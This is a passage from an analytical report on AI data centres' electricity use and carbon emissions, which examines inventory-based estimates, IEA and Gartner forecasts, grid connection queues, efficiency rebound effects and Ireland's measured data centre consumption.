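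enrichment = share of known AI sites among those a rule selects ÷ share of known AI sites in the whole test group

If 2% of the sites in a test group are known AI sites, but 12% of the sites a rule selects from that group are, the rule's enrichment is 6. A high value means the rule is good at finding sites similar to the known ones. Enrichment can't measure how many AI sites the rule missed, because nobody has a complete list to check against.

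Confirmed sites count in full. For each borderline site, the researchers altered the evidence slightly 5,000 times and recorded how often the site still qualified as AI-oriented. If a site qualified 2,500 times, half of its electricity would count towards the total.

### From a building to terawatt-hours

For each site, Xie and colleagues calculate

electricity in a year = 8,760 hours × power × stage of development × ramp-up × load factor × PUE

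The researchers use the operator's reported figure for a site's power if there is one. Otherwise they estimate the power from the number of server racks, the floor area or the number of chips. For example, a site with 2,500 racks of 40 kilowatts each has 100 megawatts of computing equipment.

The stage of development is a fraction that allows for projects companies may not complete as planned. Ramp-up allows for the time needed to fill a new building with servers. If a site takes four years to fill, it counts as a quarter full in its opening year, half full in the next, and so on. PUE applies only when the power figure covers the computing equipment alone, because a figure for the whole site already includes cooling.

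The next table gives a worked example for an invented borderline site that opened last year. The site has 100 MW of computing equipment, a load factor of 60% and a PUE of 1.2.

| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full power all year | | 876 GWh |
| Stage of development: complete | 1 | 876 GWh |
| Ramp-up: second year of four | 0.5 | 438 GWh |
| Load factor | 0.6 | 263 GWh |
| PUE | 1.2 | 315 GWh |
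| Weight for uncertain AI use | 0.5 | 158 GWh |

The researchers found 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity worldwide in 2024, including 9.2 GW in the United States. They estimated that the worldwide capacity used 57.2 TWh that year, an average of 6.5 GW, or 47% of the maximum. Multiplying 13.8 GW by the hours in a year would give 121 TWh, more than twice the estimated consumption.

### Why the total is so low

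The 57.2 TWh from the building inventory is 55% of the roughly 103 TWh that the IEA's figures imply for AI-focused data centres in 2024.

An earlier IEA figure is much closer to the building inventory's 57 TWh. According to a later article by de Vries-Gao, the agency estimated in its 2025 report that AI systems used 15% of data centre electricity in 2024, or about 62 TWh. This figure may cover only the AI servers, while the 103 TWh covers whole sites, including cooling and other equipment. But the building inventory also includes cooling, so its closeness to the IEA figure may be a coincidence.

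Missed sites are the most likely reason for the low total. Operators often publish nothing about what a building contains, and a company that rents part of a data centre for its AI servers may leave no public trace. Epoch AI runs a separate, well-resourced search for the largest AI data centres, using satellite images and permits. According to its *AI data centers*, the resulting database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

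The missing sites are probably not spread evenly across countries. In the inventory, the United States accounts for 66% of AI's electricity use in 2024, compared with 45% of the electricity used by all data centres in the IEA's estimates. This may reflect a real American lead in AI, but part of the difference could arise because American permits, utility filings and company announcements are easier to find than their equivalents in some other countries.

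Mixed-use sites, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Xie and colleagues count a data centre as AI-oriented if there is good evidence of AI there, even if it also runs other work. The weights do not correct for this, because they reflect how strong the evidence is, not how much of the site's electricity AI uses. A confirmed site that uses a third of its electricity for AI still counts in full. If the IEA's figure for 2024 is about right, missed sites must use much more electricity than this overcount adds.

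The published range for the total, from 54.8 to 59.1 TWh, is much too narrow to allow for these problems. The researchers produced it by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with different values for load factor, ramp-up, PUE and other uncertain inputs, but they kept the list of sites and their AI weights fixed. The range therefore shows how uncertain the total would be if the list were correct. If the list contained only two-thirds of AI's true electricity use, the correct total would be 86 TWh, far outside the range.

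A range like this can also be narrow because independent errors tend to cancel. If 100 equal sites each have an unrelated error of about 30%, the error in their total is about 3%. But if every load factor is too low for the same reason, the errors add up.

The inventory is best read as a partial count of AI data centres, so 57 TWh is probably too low as a world total. It is more useful for details that chip counts don't include, such as which grids the identified sites use.

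### Carbon dioxide and the choice of site

The AI-oriented data centres in the inventory caused greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 20.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, about 0.05% of the world's energy emissions. Xie and colleagues project that under current government policies these emissions will reach 68.7 million tonnes in 2030, while electricity use rises to about 250 TWh. Emissions would grow more slowly than electricity use (3.4-fold compared with 4.4-fold) because most grids are becoming cleaner.

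Both totals depend heavily on location. Sweden's electricity causes about 7 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, France's 43 grams and Poland's 554 grams. At those rates, 57.2 TWh would cause 0.4 million tonnes in Sweden, 2.5 million in France and 32 million in Poland. The projections for 2030 show the same effect on a smaller scale:

| Location | Electricity in 2030 | Emissions in 2030 | Emissions per kWh |
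|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 177 TWh | 50.1 million tonnes | 283 g |
| China | 15.2 TWh | 7.0 million tonnes | 461 g |
| United Kingdom | 8.1 TWh | 0.7 million tonnes | 86 g |
| World | about 250 TWh | 68.7 million tonnes | about 275 g |

China's AI data centres would use less than twice as much electricity as the United Kingdom's but cause ten times the emissions. If companies moved a terawatt-hour of planned electricity use from China to the United Kingdom, global electricity use would not change, but emissions estimated by this method would fall by 375,000 tonnes.

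A cleaner grid can offset the emissions from growing demand, but rarely completely. In Oregon, AI's electricity use is projected to nearly double by 2030, but emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about three-quarters, so total emissions roughly halve. Under current policies, AI's emissions fall in only six of the 80 countries and US states in the study. If every country followed a path to net zero emissions by 2050, that number would rise to 32. AI's global emissions in 2030 would then be 48.3 million tonnes, 30% less than under current policies but still more than twice the 2024 figure.

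### Gas turbines outside the grid

A data centre with its own power plant does not benefit when the local grid becomes cleaner. Grid connections can take years in the United States, and some developers have turned to behind-the-meter generation, mostly from natural gas. For a site that uses both sources, the inventory blends them:

emissions per kWh = (1 − b) × grid emissions per kWh + b × on-site emissions per kWh

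where b is the share of the site's electricity that its own plant supplies. Suppose the grid emits 250 grams per kilowatt-hour and an on-site gas turbine emits 550 grams. A data centre that gets half its electricity from each causes 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the grid's emissions then fall to 100 grams, the data centre's fall only to 325 grams.

The gas turbines that xAI installed at its Memphis data centre already raise the emissions of Tennessee's AI data centres from the grid average of 330 grams per kilowatt-hour to 512 grams.

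The total effect is larger in Texas. If the state's grid did not become cleaner, AI data centres there would cause about 17 million tonnes of emissions in 2030. A cleaner grid would cut this to 10 million tonnes if it supplied all their electricity. But developers plan 5.3 GW of on-site generation, about half of the new capacity in the state, which raises the projection to 16 million tonnes.

Xie and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply 20% of the electricity used by AI data centres in the United States in 2030. Most would be simple-cycle gas turbines, which companies can install quickly but which waste more heat than the combined-cycle plants that utilities usually build for steady supply. The researchers call the extra emissions compared with using the grid a behind-the-meter penalty. In the net zero scenario, the American penalty would be about 17 million tonnes, or 35% of AI's worldwide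 emissions, which is more than all AI data centres outside the United States would emit.

The penalty is largest in that scenario because the grid electricity that the turbines replace causes the fewest emissions, while the turbines burn the same amount of gas in every scenario.

These projections depend on plans that may change. The IEA found that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects for US data centres. Some sites may also switch to the grid once they get a connection, and the inventory's projections do not account for this.

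Even so, the assumed amount of on-site power is not unusually high. Twenty per cent of 177 TWh averages about 4 GW over a year. The IEA expects the world's data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States, and says that reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centres need. If average demand is about half of the maximum, this capacity would supply an average of roughly 4 to 10 GW. The inventory's figure is at the bottom of that range, though the IEA's covers all data centres, not only those for AI.

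### Other estimates of AI's emissions

*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimates AI's 2025 emissions at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It multiplies an estimate of AI's power demand by the average emissions per unit of electricity used by data centres.

The low end of the range is based on AI systems drawing 9.4 GW all year, the estimate for the end of 2024, and the high end on 23 GW, the projection for the end of 2025. Neither is likely, because demand grew during the year. The midpoint of 16.2 GW gives a better estimate, 56 million tonnes.

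De Vries-Gao calculated emissions per kilowatt-hour from the IEA's estimate that data centres of all kinds caused 182 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. Dividing this by the 460 TWh generated for them gave 396 grams. But data centres consumed only about 415 TWh, because the rest was lost on the way. Dividing by 415 TWh instead gives 439 grams per kilowatt-hour consumed, which would raise de Vries-Gao's results by 11% and their midpoint to about 62 million tonnes.

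The IEA's estimate for all data centre emissions, 182 million tonnes, is about nine times the inventory's 20.4 million tonnes for AI in the same year. The inventory's sites account for 11% of data centre emissions but 14% of data centre electricity, so their electricity appears to be slightly cleaner than average. The inventory's average for AI data centres in 2024 is 357 grams per kilowatt-hour. De Vries-Gao found an average of 356 grams by adding up the electricity and emissions reported by eight technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

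Most of the disagreement about AI's emissions therefore comes from disagreement about how much electricity AI uses. If AI-focused data centres used 103 TWh in 2024, as the IEA's figures imply, then at 357 grams per kilowatt-hour they caused about 37 million tonnes of emissions rather than 20 million. The total would be higher if the missing sites are mostly on coal-heavy grids. The Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent, for example, report 640 and 570 grams per kilowatt-hour.

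In *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024) give a much higher estimate of emissions per kilowatt-hour for the United States. They studied 2,132 data centres and concluded that these caused 105 million tonnes of emissions in a year, and that their electricity caused 48% more emissions per kilowatt-hour than the national average. Such a gap is possible if data centres cluster where coal and gas supply most of the power.

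De Vries-Gao doubts the result, which implies emissions of 548 grams per kilowatt-hour. An earlier study found 437 grams for 2018, and American electricity has become cleaner since then. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other American companies report 320 to 350 grams, and the inventory gives 374 grams for AI data centres in the United States. These figures cover different groups of data centres, but together they suggest that 548 grams is too high.

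Matthews, Tavoni and You, with co-authors, estimated that AI servers in the United States could cause 24 to 44 million tonnes of emissions a year between 2024 and 2030. The location of the servers was one of the main uncertainties in their estimate. In the inventory, US emissions rise from 14.2 million tonnes in 2024 to 50.1 million in 2030, with a midpoint of 32 million, so the two estimates are broadly consistent.

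None of these totals covers the full climate effect. The inventory, for instance, leaves out emissions from making chips and constructing buildings, as well as methane leaks from natural gas extraction and transport. The missing methane matters most for sites that depend on gas.

### Average and marginal emissions

All of these estimates use a grid's average emissions, which are its total emissions divided by its total electricity output. Average emissions can be very different from marginal emissions, which are the additional emissions that result from additional demand.

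Suppose a grid supplies 100 TWh a year, of which 60 TWh comes from nuclear and wind power with no direct emissions, and 40 TWh from gas plants that emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. The grid's average is 180 grams. If a new data centre uses 438 GWh a year, the average method assigns it 79,000 tonnes of emissions. But the nuclear plants and wind farms were already producing as much as they could, so the gas plants have to supply the extra electricity, which raises their emissions by 197,000 tonnes.

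Over a longer period the marginal figure can change. If steady demand from the data centre leads a company to build a wind farm it would not otherwise have built, the additional emissions may be lower than the average. If the demand leads a utility to build a gas plant or keep an old coal plant open, they may be higher. The figure depends on what would have happened without the data centre, which cannot be measured.

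Average emissions are the right choice for dividing a known total among its users. In the example, 100 TWh at 180 grams gives 18 million tonnes, which is what the grid emitted. Assigning every user the marginal 450 grams would give 45 million tonnes, two and a half times the real total. Marginal emissions are more useful for deciding whether or where to build a data centre, because they measure how much the decision would change emissions.

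The choice also affects the behind-the-meter penalty, because the inventory compares on-site turbines with the grid's average emissions. If the grid would have served the new data centres mainly by burning more gas, the turbines added less to emissions than this comparison suggests. Some penalty would probably remain, since simple-cycle turbines are less efficient than most large gas plants.

Many technology companies buy enough renewable energy certificates or wind and solar power to match part or all of their consumption, and report lower emissions as a result. Xie and colleagues give no credit for these purchases unless a plant physically supplies the site. That is reasonable for tracing where the electricity comes from, but it leaves out any new wind or solar farm that a contract helped to finance.

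Researchers can look for the marginal effect in records from power stations instead of using a grid average. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) links releases of AI models to their developers' data centres, then examines fossil-fuel generators within 20 miles of them. But electricity travels much farther than 20 miles, so the plant that responds to a data centre's demand may be in another state.

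## Forecasts of data centre electricity, from 1999 to 2030

Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so utilities and governments have to plan for data centres that do not exist yet. Researchers have been forecasting the electricity use of computers since the 1990s, and some of the older forecasts can now be checked.

### Half the grid by 2009

In a May 1999 Forbes article, *Dig More Coal: The PCs Are Coming*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and that all computing used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's output within a decade.

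Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked each input and concluded that the estimate for the internet was about eight times too high. For example, Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its peripherals needed 1,000 watts, but a computer and monitor of the time drew closer to 150. The lab later inventoried all US office and network equipment and found that it used 74 TWh a year, about 2% of the country's electricity.

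The forecast was far too high. US data centres used about 60 TWh in 2014, roughly 1.5% of the country's electricity, and adding any plausible amount for home computers and other electronics would not bring the total near half. Part of the error came from the starting estimate, because a forecast that starts eight times too high will still be eight times too high a decade later, even if its growth rate is right.

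### The forecast of 2015 and the efficiency of the 2010s

*On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, 2015) forecast how much electricity the world's data centres would use in 2030, based on internet traffic and an allowance for improving efficiency. The last column of the table shows how fast use would have to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to reach the 2030 figure in each of the paper's cases.

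| Case | Forecast for 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Best | about 1,140 TWh | 19% |
| Expected | about 2,970 TWh | 44% |
| Worst | about 7,930 TWh | 75% |

Data centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, so only the best case still looks plausible. If it turns out about right, the cause will be AI, which had little to do with the traffic growth that Andrae and Edler extrapolated.

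Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues showed in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) why forecasts of this kind had been too high. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in the world's data centres rose by about 550%, but their electricity use rose by only about 6%, to 205 TWh. Energy per unit of computing therefore fell by 84%, or about 20% a year.

Processors and storage drives improved, and software let several customers share a server that would otherwise have been mostly idle. Companies also moved their work from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres that needed much less cooling.

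If computing grows by a fraction g each year and energy per unit of computing falls by a fraction e, then

yearly growth in electricity = (1 + g) × (1 − e) − 1

A rise of 550% in eight years means that g was about 26%. In the next table, g stays at that rate and only e changes. Each result is a multiple of the starting electricity use.

| Yearly fall in energy per unit of computing | After 8 years | After 15 years |
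|---|---|---|
| 20.3% (the actual rate, 2010 to 2018) | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| None | 6.5 | 33 |

A long forecast can fail even if none of its assumptions is absurd, because errors in the assumed rate of efficiency improvement compound. A forecaster who predicted the growth of computing perfectly, but expected efficiency to improve by 10% a year instead of 20%, would have overestimated electricity use by a factor of 2.6 after eight years and a factor of six after fifteen.

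Masanet and colleagues thought that computing could double again with almost no extra electricity if companies and governments pursued further efficiency gains. In the IEA's series, however, data centres' electricity use rose by 80% between 2020 and 2025. This does not quite refute them, because computing may have more than doubled in that time, but a forecast that extended the flat trend of the 2010s would also have been wrong.

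### The IEA's 2024 forecast for 2026

In January 2024 the IEA forecast that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies would together use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, according to the extracts in *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). The central forecast was just over 800 TWh, up from 460 TWh in 2022. Cryptocurrencies accounted for about 160 TWh of that, leaving about 640 TWh for data centres.

There is no final total for 2026 yet, but two estimates are close. Gartner forecasts 565 TWh. The IEA expects use to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 945 TWh in 2030, which implies about 555 TWh in 2026 if growth is steady. Adding Our World in Data's estimate of 150 to 200 TWh for cryptocurrency mining brings the total to between 705 and 765 TWh. The total will probably fall within the forecast range, 5% to 12% below its centre, which is a good result for a forecast in a fast-changing industry.

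The regional forecasts did much worse. The last column below again assumes steady growth from the IEA's 2025 figure to its projection for 2030.

| Region | 2024 forecast for 2026 | Now estimated for 2025 | Implied for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | almost 260 TWh | 224 TWh | about 255 TWh |
| China | about 300 TWh | 117 TWh | about 140 TWh |
| Europe (forecast for the EU only) | almost 150 TWh | 72 TWh | about 80 TWh |

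The forecast for the United States, which S&P Global (2024) also reported, was nearly exact. The forecasts for China and the EU were about twice the likely outcome. The three forecasts add up to about 710 TWh, more than the 640 TWh that the central forecast left for data centres worldwide, so the regional and world figures could not all have been right.

The starting points were probably too high. The 2024 forecast implied that data centres used about 350 TWh in 2022, but later that year the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* gave a range of 240 to 340 TWh. The agency had also named 5G mobile networks as a major source of growth in China, so the Chinese figure may have included some telecommunications equipment that the newer estimates leave out.

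The IEA's forecast for AI was cautious. The agency calculated that the AI servers Nvidia shipped in 2023 would use 7.3 TWh a year, and expected AI's demand to grow at least tenfold by 2026, which would be at least 73 TWh. AI servers had already passed that level in 2025, when Gartner put their use at 95 TWh. The forecast for the world total was nearly right partly because it was too low for AI and too high for everything else.

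### Why electricity use may not stay flat again

Mytton argues that the largest efficiency gain of the 2010s, the move from inefficient server rooms to cloud data centres, cannot happen twice. AI companies already put their servers in hyperscale buildings, so their new capacity is efficient from the start.

Moving a server from an average enterprise site to a hyperscale one cuts the electricity needed to run it by 40%, based on the IEA's power usage effectiveness (PUE) figures of 1.89 and 1.13 respectively. If the server is already in the hyperscale site, eliminating all cooling and other overheads would save less than 12%.

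Some of the earlier opportunity to save electricity remains. Enterprise data centres still used 115 TWh in 2025, of which computing equipment took 61 TWh. At the hyperscale PUE, the same equipment would need about 69 TWh in total, a saving of 46 TWh. But data centre electricity use grew by about 70 TWh in 2025, so this saving would offset only eight months of growth at that rate. Sharing servers more efficiently would save more, but probably not enough to keep total data centre electricity use flat for a decade.

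Chips and software are still improving quickly. Over the past decade the best AI chips have delivered 30% to 40% more calculations per watt each year, and the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance has halved about every eight months. In the formula above, e remains high, but AI has raised g so much that these improvements cannot keep up.

### What the current projections assume

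In its central projection, the IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, almost twice as much as in 2025 and about 3% of the world's electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the agency forecasts 33,600 TWh for all uses, which makes the share 2.8%. AI-focused data centres account for 465 TWh of the 950 TWh, three times their 2025 use. The United States and China account for almost 80% of the growth in data centres' electricity use.

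The IEA also models three alternatives to this central Base Case.

| IEA case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Strong demand, with shortages of equipment and grid connections | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and shortages ease | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services, met with less electricity | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
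| Headwinds | Slower adoption, investment and construction | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

The agency bases its cases on expected server shipments. In the Base Case, manufacturers ship 2.2 times as many accelerators in 2030 as in 2025, and companies add about 20 GW of AI servers a year by then.

The cases for 2030 are close together because the IEA thinks supply will limit growth. A transformer takes two to three years to arrive and a gas turbine about five, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. AI chips also need a special type of memory, and analysts estimate that its manufacturers can supply enough for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year until 2027. If these servers drew half their capacity on average, they would use about 110 TWh a year, excluding cooling. The Base Case adds an average of 92 TWh a year, so there is not much room for faster growth in the next few years.

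Funding could also run short. The Base Case implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year. Leading technology companies plan capital expenditure of $715 billion in 2026, mostly for data centres. Their spending would not have to grow much, but it would have to stay near that level for five years, and it already takes almost all the cash they generate. If lenders or shareholders lose confidence, the Headwinds Case becomes more likely.

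In the High Efficiency Case, the entire net saving comes from enterprise data centres. Compared with the Base Case, they use 107 TWh in 2030 instead of 213 TWh, while hyperscale and colocation sites use slightly more. The migration of the 2010s appears to continue in this case, which suggests that it can still slow growth but is too small to stop it.

The projections for 2035 are much less certain, and the IEA calls them exploratory. In the Base Case, growth slows from 14% a year before 2030 to less than 5% a year afterwards. If it continued at 14%, data centres would use about 1,840 TWh in 2035, more than in the Lift-Off Case. The shipment forecasts cover only about five years, so the projected slowdown is based largely on the IEA's judgment about how AI, chips and efficiency will develop.

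The lower end of the IEA's range for 2035 has risen since the previous edition. The 2025 cases ran from about 700 TWh to over 1,700 TWh, with about 970 TWh in the High Efficiency Case. The 2026 tables run from 942 to 1,637 TWh, although the text of the same publication still gives 700 to 1,700. The narrower range does not necessarily reflect better knowledge of 2035, since the IEA says that uncertainty widens after 2030.

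Gartner expects data centres to use more than 1,200 TWh in 2030, at least 19% above even the IEA's Lift-Off Case. That requires growth of about 22% a year from 2025, compared with 14% in the IEA's Base Case. The two organisations' totals for 2025 were 8% apart, so nearly all of their disagreement is about growth after that year. Gartner expects AI servers to use over 80% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025. Chip and power shortages could prevent that increase, so the 2026 figure will be an early test of which projection is better.

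The IEA published its latest *World Energy Outlook*, an annual set of scenarios for the whole energy system, in November 2026. Its main scenarios changed little from the year before, even though the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil and gas supplies, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*. This is weak evidence about data centres, which use too little energy to change the totals much. The scenarios also differ mainly in government policy on energy and climate, whereas the data centre cases differ in how quickly people adopt AI and how efficient it becomes.

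### Projections for the United States

The US projections collected by Mytton cover a wider range than the IEA's cases for the world.

| Projection | Year | Electricity | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 edition | 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 13–27% from 2023 |
| IEA Base Case | 2030 | 426 TWh | 15% from 2024 |
| EPRI | 2030 | 383–793 TWh | 13–28% from 2024 |

Berkeley Lab's range depends mainly on how many AI chips companies install and how heavily they use them. EPRI's depends on how many planned data centres developers complete and how much power each one draws.

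Berkeley Lab's newer estimate for 2025, about 234 TWh, gives an early check on the forecast range for 2028. Use would have to grow by 12% a year to reach the low end of 325 TWh, and by 35% a year to reach the high end of 580 TWh. It grew by about 22% in 2025, and three more years at that rate would bring it to about 425 TWh, near the middle of the range.

The top of EPRI's range is hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection for the world. If US data centres used 793 TWh in 2030, they would account for 84% of the 945 TWh the IEA projects, compared with 46% of the world total in 2025. Mytton doubts the highest scenarios because companies have a strong financial incentive to improve efficiency, and expects roughly 400 to 600 TWh around the end of the decade. That range is reasonable, but companies had the same incentive in 2025, when use still grew by more than a fifth.

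### Why connection requests overstate future demand

To connect a data centre to the grid, developers apply to a utility or grid operator, which queues the project and studies whether the grid can supply it. These queues have grown much faster than electricity use. In Texas, requests from large users rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The state grid's record demand is 85 GW.

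Data centres made up about three-quarters of the Texas queue in 2024. If they still do, the queue contains about 170 GW of them. At the world average load factor of 48%, they would use about 725 TWh a year, 1.5 times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. The IEA expects data centres in the United States to use about 200 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. Even if all that growth were in Texas, it would be little more than a quarter of what the data centres in the queue would use.

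One reason for the gap is that developers often apply to utilities in several places before they choose a site. Applying costs little compared with building a data centre, and waiting for one utility's answer before asking another could delay a project by years. Each request is genuine, but adding them up nationally means counting the same project several times.

Many other projects never get built because the developer lacks a customer, finance, equipment or local permission. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition and other local concerns blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion. Some applicants hold only an option on land and hope to sell the site once it has a grid connection.

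Completed data centres usually draw less than they requested, too, because developers oversize the connection and fill the building gradually. Suppose a developer wants one 300 MW data centre and applies to three utilities:

| Step | Power | If drawn all year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to three utilities | 900 MW | 7.9 TWh |
| Connection for the one site built | 300 MW | 2.6 TWh |
| Highest draw once the site is full | 225 MW | 2.0 TWh |
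| Average draw | 150 MW | 1.3 TWh |

The requests are six times the average draw, even with no cancelled projects. But a grid operator cannot plan for the average alone, because the lines and power stations must handle the highest draw, 225 MW.

Other countries have similar queues. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In Alberta, Canada, requests reached 16 GW, also above the province's peak, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW. In the Middle East, developers have proposed almost 10 GW, but the IEA expects capacity to rise only from 0.4 GW in 2025 to 0.7 GW in 2030.

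Lists of planned data centres are more useful when researchers remove speculative projects. A project that has land and finance, with equipment on order, is good evidence of future demand. The planned commercial data centres on the IEA's worldwide list would at least double installed capacity, and capacity also doubles by 2030 in the IEA's Base Case.

Many grid operators now try to filter their queues of connection requests by asking for larger deposits, setting deadlines or connecting the projects that are ready first. Some offer faster connections to data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is short of it. Stricter rules may shrink a queue even while real demand rises, so a change in its length can be as misleading as the length itself. Utilities' forecasts based on these requests also affect prices in some electricity auctions.

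### Efficiency and rebound

Energy per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, according to the IEA, but AI-focused data centres used about 50% more electricity in 2025. The number of tasks would have risen about fifteenfold if the mix of tasks had stayed the same, but people also gave AI more demanding work.

Greater efficiency can cause part of such growth. When a task takes less electricity and computing time, it becomes cheaper, so people use more of it. The extra use cancels part of the expected saving, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent tasks a day at 100 Wh each, or 100 kWh in total, and an improvement halves the energy per task.

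| Tasks per day afterwards | Electricity per day | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 kWh | 0% |
| 1,500 | 75 kWh | 50% |
| 2,000 | 100 kWh | 100% |
| 3,000 | 150 kWh | 200% |

Above 100%, the improvement increases electricity use. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

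It is hard to tell how much of AI's growth is rebound, because some users would have started using AI anyway and others came because the models became more capable, not cheaper. The leading AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue over a year, which suggests that spending per user also rose. Measuring the rebound would require estimating how much people would have used AI if it had not become more efficient, which the IEA does not attempt.

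The time people have to read limits demand for simple chat. According to the IEA, the electricity that data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Human attention limits agents much less, because they can run unattended and give work to other agents. The IEA estimates that, for one medium-sized open model, the chips use 0.05 Wh for a simple text answer and about 50 Wh, a thousand times as much, for a task in which the model reasons and acts as an agent over four to six steps. An increase of this size can cancel several years of efficiency gains.

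Shortages strengthen the effect, because companies that cannot get enough computing will keep every available chip busy. Better software lets them do more work with the same chips, but it does not reduce the electricity the chips use. Electricity use in the next few years will therefore depend more on how many chips companies can buy and power than on the energy each task uses. If demand for AI grows more slowly, the same improvements could reduce electricity use, because operators would need fewer chips.

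### Effects on the rest of the energy system

AI also affects energy use outside data centres. If it makes workers more productive and economies richer, people will buy more goods, travel more and heat or cool larger buildings. The IEA estimated this effect using economic modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the OECD's scenarios, AI makes the world economy 1.3% to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The IEA calculated that world energy demand would then be 0.9% to 2.6% higher, or 6 to 19 exajoules. In its summary, the IEA rounds the increase to 1% to 4%, which is closer to the range for the economy than to the range for energy.

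On these figures, each extra 1% of economic output raises energy demand by about 0.7%. Demand rises less than output because AI mainly benefits services such as finance and software, and mainly in rich countries, where extra income adds relatively little to energy use. The energy estimate therefore depends on how much AI will add to output, and economists disagree widely about that. The IEA cites a forecast by Daron Acemoglu of 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years, and one by Goldman Sachs of 7%. At the same ratio, Acemoglu's forecast would mean a rise in energy demand of about 0.6% to 1.1%, and Goldman Sachs's a rise of nearly 5%.

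The IEA estimates that AI could also save 13.5 exajoules in 2035 by helping factories, buildings and vehicles use less energy. This estimate takes savings from individual case studies and assumes that whole sectors will adopt the same methods, which is optimistic. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are digital meters that can supply the data such systems need, and energy companies say that a lack of digital skills is the greatest barrier to using AI. Cheaper heating or transport could also lead people to use more of it, and this rebound would reduce the saving.

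| Effect in 2035 | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | +3.4 to +5.9 exajoules | Server shipments and four cases |
| Faster economic growth | +6 to +19 exajoules | Economic models |
| Energy savings from known applications | up to −13.5 exajoules | Case studies, widely adopted |

The IEA warns against adding the rows into a net total, because they measure different kinds of energy and their uncertainties are very different. Adding them gives anything from a fall of about 4 exajoules to a rise of about 25. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* scenarios include data centre demand but leave out the growth effect and the savings. Each of these could be larger than data centres' direct energy use, so even an accurate forecast of data centre electricity would not show whether AI raises or lowers the world's energy use.

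## Ireland and Virginia: large local shares of a small global load

Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but in 2025 they used 23% of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's. The figure for Ireland comes from meter readings, while Virginia's is an estimate.

### Ireland's meter readings

The CSO has published a figure for every year since 2015, in gigawatt-hours:

| Year | Data centres | All other customers | Data centres' share |
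|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 24,548 | 8% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 24,025 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 24,493 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 24,551 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 24,242 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 24,930 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

Over the decade, data centres' electricity use rose sixfold while all other use rose by 8%, so data centres accounted for 77% of the growth in Irish consumption. In 2023 they began using more electricity than all the country's urban homes combined, according to The Star's *Ireland data centres consume more power than houses* (2024). Urban and rural homes together used 28% of Ireland's electricity in 2025.

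Meter readings have errors too. The CSO may miss small data centres, and it probably counts server rooms inside office buildings as part of the office. These errors are probably much smaller than the 76% gap between the highest and lowest estimates of the world total for 2025.

Irish households use the most electricity on winter evenings, when data centres still draw about as much as they do in summer. Data centre use mostly rises from one quarter to the next, whatever the season, and it averaged 0.90 GW in the last three months of 2025.

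Data centres came to Ireland because American technology companies already ran much of their European business from Dublin, corporate taxes were low, and the cool climate makes cooling cheaper. Politicians also encouraged the industry. Eamon Ryan, a former environment minister, has defended his part in making Ireland "the world's leading centre of data centres", according to The Irish Times' *Data centres accounted for more than fifth of Ireland’s electricity usage* (2025). Dublin has 97% of the country's data centres, according to *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Matheson.

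### Connecting to the Irish grid

EirGrid runs Ireland's high-voltage grid, and ESB Networks runs the local lines. In November 2021 their regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told them to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU considered a moratorium inappropriate, but its criteria were so strict that they amounted to one in practice, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

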